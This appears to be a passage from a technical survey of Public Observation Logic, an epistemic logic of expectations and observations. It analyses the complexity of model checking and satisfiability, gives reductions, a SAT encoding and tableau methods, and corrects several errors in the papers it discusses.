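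A single expression that checked every neighbouring pair of transitions could be very long, because it would have to follow the automaton through its whole run. An expression that checks alternate pairs only has to carry one state over from one transition to the next before starting afresh. This gives 3n+1 expressions of polynomial length. With one world for each expression, and the end marker as before, the formula is true exactly when the automata accept a common non-empty word. The translation can check directly whether they all accept the empty word.

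Expressions can also make the check hard when the model has very few worlds. Suppose an agent i cannot tell s from t, the fact p is true only at s, and the expectations are `Σ*#` at s and `π#` at t. Then ⟨Σ*#⟩K_i p is true at s exactly when some word over Σ does not match π, because only such a word, followed by #, removes t. Deciding whether an expression leaves out any word is another standard PSPACE-complete problem. Questions of this form, such as whether the traveller could learn from any lights that she is in France, are therefore PSPACE-hard even with one agent and two worlds. If the expectations were given as deterministic automata, the two-world case would be easy.

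### Quantifiers as observations

The reduction for alternation starts from quantified Boolean formulas. These are propositional formulas in which each variable has a quantifier, "for all" (∀) or "there is" (∃), and the order of the quantifiers matters. Ghosh gives the example

∀x∃y∀z (x ∨ ¬y) ∧ (y ∨ z).

The formula is false because when x is false, x ∨ ¬y forces y to be false, and y ∨ z then fails if z is also false. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the classic PSPACE-complete problem.

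One can think of a quantified formula as a game in which two players set the variables from left to right. The ∃ player sets the ∃ variables and tries to make the formula true, while the ∀ player sets the ∀ variables and tries to make it false. The quantified formula is true if the ∃ player can win whatever the ∀ player chooses.

The reduction assumes that the part after the quantifiers is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of variables and negated variables, as in the example. It translates the game as follows.

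| In the quantified formula | In POL |
|---|---|
| xᵢ is true | the agent observes aᵢ |
| xᵢ is false | the agent observes aᵢ′ |
| ∃xᵢ | ⟨aᵢ+aᵢ′⟩ |
| ∀xᵢ | [aᵢ+aᵢ′] |
| clause j | a world j, where only the fact pⱼ is true |
| every clause is true | K̂p₁ ∧ … ∧ K̂pₘ |

There is one agent, who cannot tell any of the worlds apart. The expectation at a clause world has one alternative for each variable or negated variable in the clause. In that alternative, the variable's letter occurs exactly once and has the value that makes the clause true, while the letters of the other variables may occur in any way. With the letters a and a′ for x, and b and b′ for y, the expectation for the clause x ∨ y is

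`(b+b′)*a(b+b′)*+(a+a′)*b(a+a′)*`.

After the agent has observed one letter for every variable, world j survives exactly when clause j is true. For example, the observation a′b′ rules out both alternatives for x ∨ y, since a′ cannot occur in the first or b′ in the second. The prefix rule doesn't change this, because every variable already has its value and later letters can't correct a wrong one.

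The last row of the table has K̂₁pⱼ, which the reduction needs, where Ghosh's thesis has K₁pⱼ. Since p₁ is true only at world 1, the agent cannot know p₁ while another clause world survives. With two or more clauses, the thesis's conjunction would therefore be false even when every clause is true. The K₁ is evidently a typo, because when Ghosh reuses the formula in a related proof, he describes it as containing only ⟨π⟩ and K̂ operators.

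### The starting world must not take sides

The proof has a gap because Chakraborty and colleagues let the formula be evaluated at any clause world. The operator [π] covers only the observations that the current world allows, and a clause world does not allow the letters that would make its own clause false.

The formula "for all x, x" is false, but its translation is true. The formula has one clause, x, so the model has one world, whose expectation is `a`. The translation is [a+a′]K̂p₁. At world 1 the letter a′ cannot occur, so [a+a′] skips it, and after a the world survives with p₁ true. In the game, this means the ∀ player cannot choose a′, which is the winning move.

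For Ghosh's example, the answer even depends on which clause world one picks. Let c and c′ be the letters for z. The translated formula is

[a+a′]⟨b+b′⟩[c+c′](K̂p₁ ∧ K̂p₂).

At world 1, the world for x ∨ ¬y, the formula is correctly false. After a′, this world allows only b′, and it then allows c′, which removes world 2. At world 2, the world for y ∨ z, the formula is true. After a′b′, this world no longer allows c′, so the ∀ player has to choose c, which makes both clauses true. After a, the ∃ player can choose b, which makes both clauses true whatever the value of z.

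The only errors are false quantified formulas whose translations are true. If the quantified formula is true, the ∃ player's winning choices also work against an opponent with fewer moves, so the translation is true at every clause world. The printed argument does not cover these errors because it is based on the assumption that the starting world allows every assignment as an observation.

Adding one world closes the gap. Let world 0 have the expectation Σ* and no true facts, put it into the same cell as the clause worlds, and evaluate the formula there. The argument then runs from the last variable back to the first:

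1. When every variable has its value, K̂p₁ ∧ … ∧ K̂pₘ is true at 0 exactly when all the clause worlds survive, so exactly when all the clauses are true.
2. Before that, world 0 always survives and allows both letters for the next variable. So ⟨aᵢ+aᵢ′⟩ is true there if at least one of the two letters leads to success, which is the meaning of ∃xᵢ. The operator [aᵢ+aᵢ′] requires both letters to lead to success, as ∀xᵢ does.

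The translated formula is therefore true at world 0 exactly when the quantified formula is true. For example, "for all x, x" is false, and its translation [a+a′]K̂p₁ is also false at world 0, because world 0 allows a′, which removes world 1.

### One pair of clauses, two orders of quantifiers

For example, the clauses x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y together mean that exactly one of the variables is true. Worlds 1 and 2 stand for the two clauses, and world 0 is the starting world.

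| Values | Observation | Surviving worlds | K̂p₁ ∧ K̂p₂ at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x true, y true | ab | 0, 1 | false |
| x true, y false | ab′ | 0, 1, 2 | true |
| x false, y true | a′b | 0, 1, 2 | true |
| x false, y false | a′b′ | 0, 2 | false |

The formula ∀x∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) becomes [a+a′]⟨b+b′⟩(K̂p₁ ∧ K̂p₂). It is true at 0 because choosing b′ after a, or b after a′, keeps both clause worlds. Swapping the quantifiers to ∃y∀x gives ⟨b+b′⟩[a+a′](K̂p₁ ∧ K̂p₂). The clause worlds allow the letters in either order, so each pair of letters leaves the same worlds as before. But the formula is now false, because a after b removes world 2 and a′ after b′ removes world 1.

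Showing that the first formula is true takes a strategy with a reply to each of the opponent's moves, because no single observation is enough. For a formula with ten ∀ variables and ten ∃ variables, alternating, a strategy has to cover 1,024 different plays, although each play is only 20 letters long. In the chain model, the evidence is one observation, but it can be exponentially long.

The clause worlds still have stars in their expectations, but these can be removed. The variables appear in a fixed order in the formula, so they can appear in that order in the expectations too. In the ∀x∃y example, world 0 can have the expectation `(a+a′)(b+b′)`, world 1 `a(b+b′)+(a+a′)b`, and world 2 `a′(b+b′)+(a+a′)b′`. The same worlds survive each observation in the table as before. In general, a clause needs one such alternative for each of its variables, so the expressions stay short. The problem is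 therefore PSPACE-hard even when neither the model nor the formula contains a star.

The problem stays in PSPACE even when a formula uses both stars and alternation, because the corrected mcPOL handles both in polynomial memory. Without stars or alternation, checking is easier but still NP-hard, as the clause worlds show.

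## Restricted questions that are cheaper to check

Stars and alternation between ⟨π⟩ and [π] make the general check hard, but many useful questions need neither. Chakraborty and colleagues define four fragments of POL and determine how hard model checking is for each. The restrictions apply only to the formula, so the expectations in the model may still contain stars, as the farming drone's do.

| Fragment | Which formulas it contains | What a user can ask | Complexity |
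|---|---|---|---|
| Word | every π is a single word; all other operators may occur | Does this plan work? | in P |
| Star-Free Existential | no stars, no [π], no K_i, and ¬ only in front of facts | Is there a plan of at most k steps? | NP-complete |
| Existential | the same, but with stars | Is there a plan of any length? | PSPACE-complete |
| Star-Free | no stars; all other operators may occur | Is one thing impossible within k steps and another possible? | PSPACE-complete |

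The existential fragments restrict ¬ because ¬⟨π⟩¬φ is equivalent to [π]φ, so unrestricted negation would bring back alternation. Their printed grammar also lacks ∨, which seems to be an oversight, since the algorithm for bounded plans has a case for it.

The complexity depends on the length of the formula written out in full. An expression such as `(Σ+ε)⁴` is shorthand for four copies of `Σ+ε`, so a search for plans of up to a million steps needs a million copies. If the length counted only the digits of the exponent, a formula could cover words exponentially longer than itself, and the problem would be PSPACE-hard again.

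### Checking a fixed plan

If every expression is a single word, each part of the formula concerns only one updated model. Consider the following formula about the farming drone:

⟨RR⟩(¬K_a water ∧ ⟨U⟩K_a water)

The formula means that after two steps to the right, agent a does not know that the drone is seeking water, but can learn this from a further step up. The first K_a water is evaluated in the model after RR, and the second in the model after RRU.

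The algorithm mcWords uses the inside-out method for plain epistemic logic, finding the worlds where each part of the formula is true, but it evaluates each part in that part's own updated model. For ⟨w⟩ψ, it first builds the model that results from observing w and then evaluates ψ there.

The table shows the steps for the drone formula.

| Part | Observed so far | Worlds in the model | Worlds where the part is true |
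|---|---|---|---|
| the first K_a water | RR | s, u | none |
| ¬K_a water | RR | s, u | s, u |
| the second K_a water | RRU | s | s |
| ⟨U⟩K_a water | RR | s, u | s |
| the part in brackets | RR | s, u | s |
| the whole formula | nothing | s, t, u | s |

The algorithm evaluates each part once and updates the model once for each letter. It therefore runs in polynomial time if every update takes time polynomial in the size of the original input, but the printed version does not guarantee this. It rewrites the expectations with the residue rules, and Chakraborty and colleagues show only that the update for a single letter takes polynomial time. Over many letters, the expressions can grow exponentially.

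For example, let the expectation be `(a+aa)*`. The rules give `(ε+a)(a+aa)*` after one a, and `(a+aa)*+(ε+a)(a+aa)*` after two. The number of copies of `(a+aa)*` grows as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two. After 40 letters there are more than 165 million copies, although every one of these residues describes the same set as `a*`. Storing each residue as a set of NFA states, as mcPOL does, avoids this growth. An NFA for `(a+aa)*` needs two states, so two bits are enough to store the residue after any number of letters. With this change, the Word fragment is in P.

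The result also assumes that the model lists its worlds one by one. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) studies compact descriptions in which a world is any combination of facts that satisfies a given rule. It proves that checking plain epistemic logic on such descriptions is PSPACE-complete even without observations. To evaluate a single K_i, a checker may have to go through exponentially many worlds that the description does not list.

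### Finding a plan of bounded length

A user with no particular plan in mind could run the word algorithm on every candidate. The drone has 341 possible sequences of up to four steps, but about 1.5 trillion of up to 20.

The problem is still in NP, because a working plan is a short certificate. Without stars, a word can use each occurrence of a letter in the expression at most once, so it is no longer than the expression. For a formula with several operators, the certificate contains a word for each ⟨π⟩ and a world for each K̂_i, and a checker can verify them in polynomial time.

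Chakraborty and colleagues describe this as an algorithm that guesses the word letter by letter. The printed version has two mistakes. It stops as soon as the guessed word belongs to π, so for `(Σ+ε)⁴`, which contains the empty word, it never gets beyond the empty observation. At world s it would therefore find no plan after which b knows "water" and a still considers patrolling possible, although RR is one. It also fails to delete the worlds that an observation rules out. A corrected version for ⟨π⟩ψ at a world s repeats these steps:

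1. If the remainder of π contains the empty word, guess whether to stop. After stopping, check ψ at s in the current model.
2. If not stopping, guess a letter, and update π and all the expectations.
3. Delete the worlds whose expectation is now ∅. Reject if s is one of them or if nothing remains of π.

Ghosh reprints the algorithm with both mistakes, but they don't affect the theorem, because the proof describes the guessing correctly.

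To prove NP-hardness, Chakraborty and colleagues use the clause worlds from the reduction for quantified formulas, with ⟨aᵢ+aᵢ′⟩ for every variable. The formula then means that some assignment makes all the clauses true. Here, evaluating it from any clause world gives the correct answer, because the assignments that the world forbids could not make all the clauses true anyway.

### Plans that give an agent knowledge

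The definitions of both existential fragments allow K̂_i but not K_i, yet the planning examples that Chakraborty and colleagues give for these fragments contain K_b water. The equivalent formula ¬K̂_b ¬water is also excluded, because ¬ can only be applied to a fact. Strictly speaking, then, their NP result does not cover their own example of a bounded plan.

Checking the example is still in NP. The formula has one ⟨π⟩ on the outside, and the part inside it contains only facts, ¬, ∧, K_i and K̂_i. After guessing a word and updating the model, the algorithm can check the inner formula in polynomial time with the inside-out method for plain epistemic logic. This works for any formula in which no observation operator occurs inside a K_i.

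Allowing K_i everywhere would make the problem harder. In the reduction for quantified formulas, the operator [a+a′] stood for "for all x", and K₁ can take its place. To see this, add two worlds where a new fact q is true. One allows only a as the value of x, the other allows only a′, and both allow any values for the other variables. The agent cannot tell these worlds from the rest. Consider the formula

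K₁(¬q ∨ ⟨a+a′⟩ψ).

The translation requires ⟨a+a′⟩ψ to be true at both new worlds, so ψ has to hold after both a and a′. With two such worlds for each "for all" variable, every quantified formula can be translated without stars or [π]. Checking star-free formulas with ⟨π⟩, K_i and K̂_i is therefore PSPACE-complete, which is a good reason to leave K_i out of the definition.

### Turning the search into a propositional formula

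Bounded planning is in NP, so a program can translate it into propositional satisfiability (SAT), the standard NP-complete problem. Programs called SAT solvers often solve large formulas quickly, although no known method solves all formulas in polynomial time.

Chakraborty and colleagues explain the translation for formulas ⟨π⟩φ where π is star-free and φ contains no observation operators. They assume the plan has a fixed length k. To search for plans of up to four steps, a program can try lengths 0 to 4 in turn. The translation uses four kinds of variables, given here with more descriptive names.

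| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| letter(j,x) | the j-th letter of the plan is x |
| state(A,j,q) | automaton A is in state q after j letters |
| surv(v) | world v survives the plan |
| true(v,ψ) | ψ is true at world v in the updated model |

There is one automaton for π and one for each world. A world's automaton accepts the beginnings of the sequences expected there. The propositional formula joins the following conditions with "and":

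- **The word.** Each position from 1 to k has exactly one letter.
- **The runs.** Each automaton begins in its start state and is in exactly one state at a time. If x leads from q to q′, then state(A,j,q) ∧ letter(j+1,x) → state(A,j+1,q′).
- **Membership.** The automaton for π ends in an accepting state, so the plan belongs to π.
- **Survival.** surv(v) is true exactly when the automaton for v ends in an accepting state. The current world s must survive.
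- **Facts.** true(v,p) is true if p is true at v, and false if p is false at v.
- **Negation and conjunction.** true(v,¬ψ) ↔ ¬true(v,ψ), and true(v,ψ∧χ) ↔ true(v,ψ) ∧ true(v,χ).
- **Knowledge.** true(v,K_i ψ) is true exactly when surv(v′) → true(v′,ψ) holds for every world v′ in i's cell around v.
- **The goal.** true(s,φ) is true.

Three of these conditions contain misprints in the original, and Ghosh repeats them:

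- The condition for the runs uses letter j instead of letter j+1, and its conclusion has the symbol for a letter where it needs the one for a state.
- Both clauses for facts apply to worlds where p is true. The variable true(v,p) would then have to be true and false at once, and the formula could have no solution.
- The condition for knowledge has true(v,ψ) where it needs true(v′,ψ). Then K_i ψ would be true at any surviving world where ψ is true, and agent a would know "water" before the drone had moved.

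The survival condition must make surv(v) true if and only if the automaton of world v accepts. If it required only that the automaton of a surviving world accepts, the solver could set surv(v) to false for a world that survives. A solution might then contain a plan after which the agent knows nothing new.

Chakraborty and colleagues assume deterministic automata because of the survival condition. An NFA can have several runs on the same word, and a solver free to choose among them could choose one that fails and so delete a surviving world. However, a DFA can be exponentially larger than the expression it comes from, so Chakraborty and colleagues rely on minimisation to keep the automata small in practice.

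Changing the condition for the runs avoids this exponential growth. The variable state(A,j+1,q′) is now true exactly when letter j+1 leads to q′ from one of the states that the NFA A can be in after j letters. The variables then record every state A can be in, so the solver doesn't have to choose a run. A accepts if at least one of its possible states after the last letter is accepting. The propositional formula then has polynomial size for every star-free π.

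### The plan right-right in clauses

The drone model is small enough that we can write out part of the translation. The question is whether, at world s, there is a two-step plan after which b knows "water" and a still considers patrolling possible. The expression π is `Σ²`, which contains every two-step sequence, so the translation can omit its automaton.

The automata for the three worlds have 12 states in all. In the clauses, none, one and more are the states of the power automaton, named after the number of wrong steps so far. These are some of the conditions:

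```
exactly one of letter(1,R), letter(1,L), letter(1,U), letter(1,D)
exactly one of letter(2,R), letter(2,L), letter(2,U), letter(2,D)

state(t,0,none)
state(t,0,none) and letter(1,R)  →  state(t,1,one)
state(t,1,one)  and letter(2,R)  →  state(t,2,more)
surv(t)  ↔  state(t,2,none) or state(t,2,one)

true(s, K_b water)  ↔  (surv(s) → true(s,water))
                       and (surv(t) → true(t,water))

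true(s, K̂_a patrol)  ↔  (surv(s) and true(s,patrol))
                        or (surv(t) and true(t,patrol))
                        or (surv(u) and true(u,patrol))
```

The whole formula has 62 variables: 8 for letters, 36 for states, 3 for survival and 15 for the truth of the five parts of φ at the three worlds. In its solution, letter(1,R) and letter(2,R) are true, and the automata run as follows.

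| Observed so far | s (water) | t (power) | u (patrol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no wrong steps | no wrong steps | start |
| R | no wrong steps | one wrong step | moving right |
| RR | no wrong steps | more than one | moving right |

So surv(s) and surv(u) are true and surv(t) is false, which makes both K_b water and K̂_a patrol true at s. The program gets the plan from the letter variables that are true in the solution.

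To check for another two-step plan, a program can add the clause ¬letter(1,R) ∨ ¬letter(2,R) and run the solver again. The solver finds no solution this time, because RR is the only two-step plan of this kind.

The number of variables grows slowly with the length of the plan. For a 20-step plan, the drone formula has 350 variables, while there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of that length. The solver may still need exponential time in the worst case, but it does not have to try the sequences one by one.

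### Guarantees and longer plans

The solver can also answer a question by finding no solution. To check the guarantee [Σ³]K_b water, for example, a program searches for a three-step sequence after which b does not know "water". If there is none, the guarantee holds.

Checking the corrected claim about agent a's knowledge, [Σ+ε]¬K_a water ∧ ⟨Σ²⟩K_a water, takes two separate searches. The first must show that no plan of zero or one steps lets a know "water", and the second must find a two-step plan that does. Both this formula and the guarantee belong to the Star-Free fragment, but neither nests ⟨π⟩ and [π] inside each other. The PSPACE-hardness proof for that fragment relies on formulas that alternate the two many times.

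A bounded search can sometimes also settle a question about plans of any length. In the drone model, observations can lead to only 19 combinations of automaton states. A shortest plan never repeats a combination, so if any plan exists, there is one of at most 18 steps. Searching plans of up to 18 steps is therefore enough to check a formula of the form ⟨Σ*⟩φ, where φ contains no observation operators. This method is impractical for models like the one with ten prime numbers, where the shortest suitable observation had over six billion letters.

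For formulas with several observation operators, Chakraborty and colleagues say only that the translation follows the same idea but is cumbersome. Each ⟨π⟩ needs its own letters, and its automata have to continue from where the enclosing observation left them. In the Star-Free Existential fragment, each part of the formula need only be true at one world, so one set of letters for each ⟨π⟩ is enough. Inside a K_i, however, the program might need a different word for every world in the cell, and further nesting could multiply the number of words.

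### Two programs and one running time

Chakraborty and colleagues implemented the translation in Python and published the code in a repository called polmc. The program uses a library for finite automata and runs the SAT solver Glucose through the Python library pySAT.

Chakraborty and colleagues report one running time, about 10 milliseconds, for checking whether agent a knows "water" after RRR. This is a toy example with three worlds and a fixed plan. The plan's letters determine the values of all the other variables, so the solver has nothing to search for, and the polynomial algorithm for words could also answer the question. This time therefore doesn't show how long it takes to find a plan, or how the running time changes with more worlds, longer plans or expectations with large deterministic automata. They do not name the computer they used, compare the program with another method,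 or give separate times for building the automata and solving the formula.

The program could also have caught a mistake in the same article. Agent a can learn "water" in two steps with the plan UU, although the article claims otherwise. The program was written for tasks like finding such a plan.

Ghosh's thesis adds a second program, for the Word fragment. It takes a formula, written as a string with `DIM` for ⟨w⟩ and `KP` for K̂_i, and a model, stored as a Python dictionary with an NFA for each world. The formula ⟨RRR⟩K_a water becomes something like `DIM(RRR,NOT(KP(a,NOT(water))))`. The program updates the NFAs letter by letter and returns the set of worlds where the formula is true. Because it works with NFAs, it does not have to rewrite regular expressions. The code includes the drone and the traffic lights as examples, but Ghosh gives no running times.

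No later tool or benchmark for POL model checking seems to have appeared. In 2025, Ghosh and colleagues still listed studying more tractable fragments as future work. Until somebody tests a program on larger models, the complexity results are the main evidence about which questions are practical to check.

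## Checking a specification when no model is given

Model checking needs a finished model. A designer who is still deciding how a robot should behave may have only a list of requirements written in POL. She wants to know whether any robot could meet them all, and what else follows from them.

A designer can use satisfiability to check whether her requirements are consistent and whether a property ψ follows from them. A formula is satisfiable if some expectation model makes it true. To find out whether ψ follows, she checks whether the requirements and ¬ψ are satisfiable together. If they are not, ψ is true wherever the requirements are. She should also check the requirements alone, because contradictory requirements imply every formula.

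### Requirements for a vacuum cleaner

*On Simple Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that Alice and Bob are watching. Its charger is down and to the left, and its dust disposal is up and to the right. Alice knows of a glitch that can cause one wrong move on the way to the dust disposal, but Bob does not. The robot is heading for the charger. The designer wants to conclude ⟨L+D⟩(K_b power ∧ K̂_a debris), which means that after some move left or down, Bob knows the robot is going to the charger, while Alice still considers the dust disposal possible.

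This doesn't follow from the requirements they list. Those requirements cover the robot's moves and what each child considers possible, but not what Bob rules out. A model in which Bob also considers it possible that the robot wanders about at random satisfies them too. The conclusion does follow from these three requirements:

- ⟨L⟩⊤ ∧ ⟨D⟩⊤: the robot can move left, and it can move down.
- K̂_a⟨L+D⟩debris: Alice considers it possible that the robot moves left or down while heading for the dust disposal.
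- K_b(power ∨ [L+D]⊥): Bob knows that the robot can move left or down only if it is heading for the charger.

Suppose the world that Alice considers possible allows L. If the robot moves left, that world survives, so Alice still considers the dust disposal possible. Every world left in Bob's cell also allows L, so by the third requirement "power" is true in all of them. The argument for D is the same.

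A list can also be satisfiable without meaning what its author intended. Ghosh describes a robot that makes an even number of moves and then charges (written c). To express that nothing follows c, Ghosh uses [cΣ*]⊥. But Σ* contains the empty word, so this formula forbids c itself, and a robot that satisfies it can never charge. The formula should be [cΣΣ*]⊥.

### Formulas without stars

The 2023 results cover formulas without repetition. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which every yes-answer has a certificate of at most exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. It contains PSPACE and is provably larger than P.

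| Formulas | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Word | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Star-Free | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME-complete |

The results for words come from public announcement logic, for which Lutz had already determined both complexity classes. Observing a after the word w has the same effect as announcing "wa can occur". The translation introduces a new fact p_wa for each word wa in the formula and replaces each observation with an announcement of the corresponding fact. For example, [a]⊥ ∧ ⟨a⟩⟨a⟩⊤ becomes [!p_a]⊥ ∧ ⟨!p_a⟩⟨!p_aa⟩⊤, where ⟨!φ⟩ means that φ is true and the rest holds after φ is announced. Both formulas are unsatisfiable, because a cannot be both impossible and the first of two events.

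Chakraborty and colleagues turn a model of the translated formula back into an expectation model by giving each world all the words whose facts are true there. This fails if p_aa is true and p_a is false, because a world that expects aa also allows a. The construction has to keep only the words whose prefixes are all marked as possible, together with the empty word.

### Building a model until it fails

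For formulas with choices, such as ⟨a+b⟩φ, the 2023 paper uses a tableau. This is a procedure that tries to build a model step by step and gives up an attempt when it reaches a contradiction. Each entry in the tableau records that a certain world survives a certain word and that a certain formula is true there afterwards. The rules add further entries:

- ⟨a⟩ψ requires the world to survive a, with ψ true afterwards.
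- K̂_i ψ creates a new world in i's cell where ψ is true.
- K_i ψ makes ψ true at every world in the cell that has survived the same word.
- For ψ ∨ χ or ⟨π+ρ⟩ψ, the procedure tries each option separately.

The formula K̂_i⟨a⟩p ∧ ⟨a⟩K_i ¬p is a small specification that no model meets.

| Step | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K̂_i⟨a⟩p and ⟨a⟩K_i ¬p are true at world 1 | the two halves of the formula |
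| 2 | ⟨a⟩p is true at world 2, in the same cell | K̂_i requires such a world |
| 3 | world 2 survives a, and p is true there | ⟨a⟩p at world 2 |
| 4 | world 1 survives a, and K_i ¬p is true there | ⟨a⟩K_i ¬p at world 1 |
| 5 | ¬p is true at world 2 after a | K_i ¬p covers every survivor in the cell |

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other. The procedure had no options to choose from, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

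Changing one letter makes the specification satisfiable. In K̂_i⟨a⟩p ∧ ⟨b⟩K_i ¬p, world 1 has to survive b instead of a. Nothing requires world 2 to survive b, so step 5 does not apply and the procedure stops without a contradiction. Each world's expectation consists of the longest words recorded for it, so world 1 expects b and world 2 expects a. The proposition p is true only at world 2. Observing b removes world 2, and i then knows ¬p.

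The printed rules mishandle the empty word ε. No rule applies to ⟨ε⟩ψ, and the rules derive ψ from [ε]ψ but not from [ε+a]ψ. The procedure would therefore accept ¬p ∧ [ε+a]p, which is unsatisfiable because [ε+a]p implies p. The rules become complete for these cases if they treat ⟨ε⟩ψ as ψ and derive ψ from [π]ψ whenever the language of π contains the empty word.

### How large the model can get

Without stars, no word in the tableau is longer than the formula, but there can be exponentially many words, and each may need its own world. Consider three requirements about the first n events:

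1. The current world always allows both a and b as the next event.
2. After any n events, agent i still considers q possible.
3. Agent i knows that a world where q is true never allows both a and b as the next event.

After each of the 2ⁿ sequences of n events, some world with q must remain. By the third requirement, each such world remains after only one sequence of that length. The model therefore needs 2ⁿ worlds with q, or 1,048,576 for twenty events, although the formula's length is polynomial in n.

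This contradicts a step in the 2023 proof that limits each world to polynomially many new worlds. The NEXPTIME bound still holds because the tableau forms a tree of polynomial height, so even with exponentially many branches at each world, the total number of worlds is at most exponential.

For the matching lower bound, Chakraborty and colleagues translate a tiling problem into a formula. The problem is to fill a 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ grid with tiles so that touching edges have the same colour and a given tile is in one corner. The formula describes a binary tree of worlds. Alternating between two agents gives a way to move down the tree one level at a time, as with the chain of worlds in the proof for model checking. Each leaf stands for a pair of positions, one in copy A of the tiling and one in copy B, and its facts give the tile at each. If the two positions are neighbours, the tiles must match.

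Many leaves share the same position in A, and they must all agree on its tile. The formula uses observations to enforce this. Each leaf allows only the sequence of letters that spells its own position in A, so after that sequence only the leaves with that position remain, and the formula requires them all to have the same tile. For n = 10, the square has about a million cells and the tree about 1.1 trillion leaves, while the formula describes a tree of depth 40. The printed formulas omit two conditions that are easy to add: the copies must agree with each other, and horizontal neighbours must lie in the same row (and vertical ones in the same column).

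The tiling proof needs two agents. For one agent, the 2023 paper adapts the translation of quantified Boolean formulas. The adaptation has the same gap as the model-checking version, because the current world must again be a clause world. The proof works if the current world must instead allow every assignment and the model has one world for each variable or negated variable in a clause. Chakraborty and colleagues conjecture that the one-agent problem is also NEXPTIME-complete.

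### Replacing expectations with bubbles

The tableau procedure can run forever on formulas that contain a star. For example, p ∧ ⟨a*⟩¬p is unsatisfiable because observations never change facts. But to satisfy ⟨a*⟩¬p, the procedure can either make ¬p true now, which contradicts p, or process an observation a and return to the same formula. If it always takes the second option, it never terminates.

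Ghosh and colleagues therefore take a different approach, presented at a conference in Melbourne in November 2025. They start from the closure of φ, which contains the parts of φ, their negations, and the formulas obtained by taking its observation expressions apart. Its size is proportional to the length of φ. If we merge all worlds where the same closure formulas are true, at most 2^c worlds remain, where c is the number of formulas in the closure. For many logics such a bound is enough, because a program can try every model up to that size.

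In POL each world also has an expectation, and the expression for it can be arbitrarily long, so a program cannot try every expectation. For example, ⟨a*⟩p is true at a world where p is true and the expectation is `a*`, `(aa)*`, `(aaa)*` or any other in this series.

The solution is to leave expectations out. A bubble describes the updated model after some observation by giving its worlds, the agents' uncertainty between them, and the closure formulas true at each world. It needs no expectations because formulas such as ⟨a⟩⊤ already record what can happen next. A bubble transition structure connects bubbles with arrows labelled by letters, with at most one arrow per letter from each bubble. Its main conditions are:

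- An arrow may remove worlds but never adds any, and it leaves the facts and the agents' uncertainty at the surviving worlds unchanged.
- ⟨a⟩ψ is true at a world exactly when the world survives the arrow for a and ψ is true there afterwards.
- If ⟨π⟩ψ is true at a world, some path spells a word of π and leads to a bubble where the world survives and ψ is true.
- φ is true at some world of the first bubble.

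The third condition rules out endless postponement. A structure for p ∧ ⟨a*⟩¬p would need a path to a bubble where ¬p is true at the same world. No arrow can change the truth value of p, so no such structure exists.

The formula [a]⊥ ∧ K̂_i(⟨a⟩(p∨q) ∧ [a*]⟨a⟩(p∨q)) has a structure with two bubbles. It means that a cannot occur here, but i considers possible a world where a can occur any number of times, with p or q true. The first bubble contains the current world s and another world t, and the second contains only t. The arrow for a leads from the first bubble to the second, and from the second back to itself. We recover a world's expectation by reading the structure as an automaton whose accepting states are the bubbles containing that world, which gives `ε` for s and `a*` for t.

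A given formula has only finitely many bubbles, and Ghosh's December 2024 thesis uses this fact in an algorithm that tries every possible structure. There can be doubly exponentially many bubbles, so the algorithm needs doubly exponential memory, which puts the problem in 2EXPSPACE. The thesis gives no matching lower bound.

### The translation into a logic of programs

The 2025 paper lowers the bound to doubly exponential time by translating POL into deterministic propositional dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs. In this logic, ⟨π⟩ψ means that some run of the program π leads to a state where ψ is true. Each basic step a has at most one outcome, so ⟨a⟩p ∧ ⟨a⟩¬p is unsatisfiable. POL observations are deterministic in the same way, because observing a in a model always gives the same updated model.

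This logic has no knowledge operators, so the translation numbers the 2^c possible worlds and describes them with facts such as "world 5 has survived", "i cannot tell world 5 from world 8" and "ψ is true at world 8". Then K̂_i ψ is true at world 5 if ψ is true at some surviving world that i cannot tell from world 5. Further conditions keep fixed which worlds each agent can tell apart and stop removed worlds from returning. The translated formula is exponentially long, and checking satisfiability in deterministic propositional dynamic logic takes exponential time in the length of the formula, so the procedure takes doubly exponential time.

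### A formula that needs infinitely many worlds

The bound of 2^c worlds is wrong, however, and the translation depends on it. The three requirements that forced 2ⁿ worlds show why. With stars, they can cover any number of events:

[(a+b)*](⟨a⟩⊤ ∧ ⟨b⟩⊤ ∧ K̂_i q) ∧ K_i(¬q ∨ [(a+b)*]([a]⊥ ∨ [b]⊥))

After k events, the model must contain at least 2ᵏ worlds with q. This holds for every k, so the formula has no finite model. The definition allows infinite models, and the formula has one. In that model, the current world has the expectation `(a+b)*` and q is false there. For every word over a and b, the model also has a world where q is true and the expectation is exactly that word.

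The error comes from merging worlds. The worlds that expect `aa` and `ab` satisfy the same closure formulas at the start, so they are merged into one world that keeps only one of the two expectations. After the other sequence is observed, the world that should remain is missing.

The bound fails even if only finite models are allowed. A formula of length polynomial in n can use n extra letters as the digits of a binary counter and stop the events after 2ⁿ−1 steps. Any model that satisfies the formula has at least 2^(2ⁿ−1) worlds.

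The translation therefore gives the answer "unsatisfiable" for the formula above, although the formula has a model. The proof in Ghosh's thesis merges worlds in the same way, so neither proof establishes an upper bound for full POL, or even that an algorithm exists. This problem doesn't affect the NEXPTIME result for star-free formulas, because the tableau doesn't merge worlds.

### Encoding a Turing machine

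The lower bound does not depend on the number of worlds either. Ghosh and colleagues start from alternating Turing machines, whose steps are moves in a game between an ∃ player and a ∀ player. With exponential memory, these machines solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME.

The leaves of a binary tree stand for positions in the machine's memory, as in the tiling proof. Observing a or b makes one of the machine's two possible moves. The memory contents change but facts in POL do not, so the formula represents a symbol by a letter that can occur at the leaf. A memory cell's content after a move depends on that cell and its two neighbours, so each leaf holds three positions, one in each of three identical copies of the memory. A leaf with three consecutive positions has enough information to determine the middle cell's next symbol.

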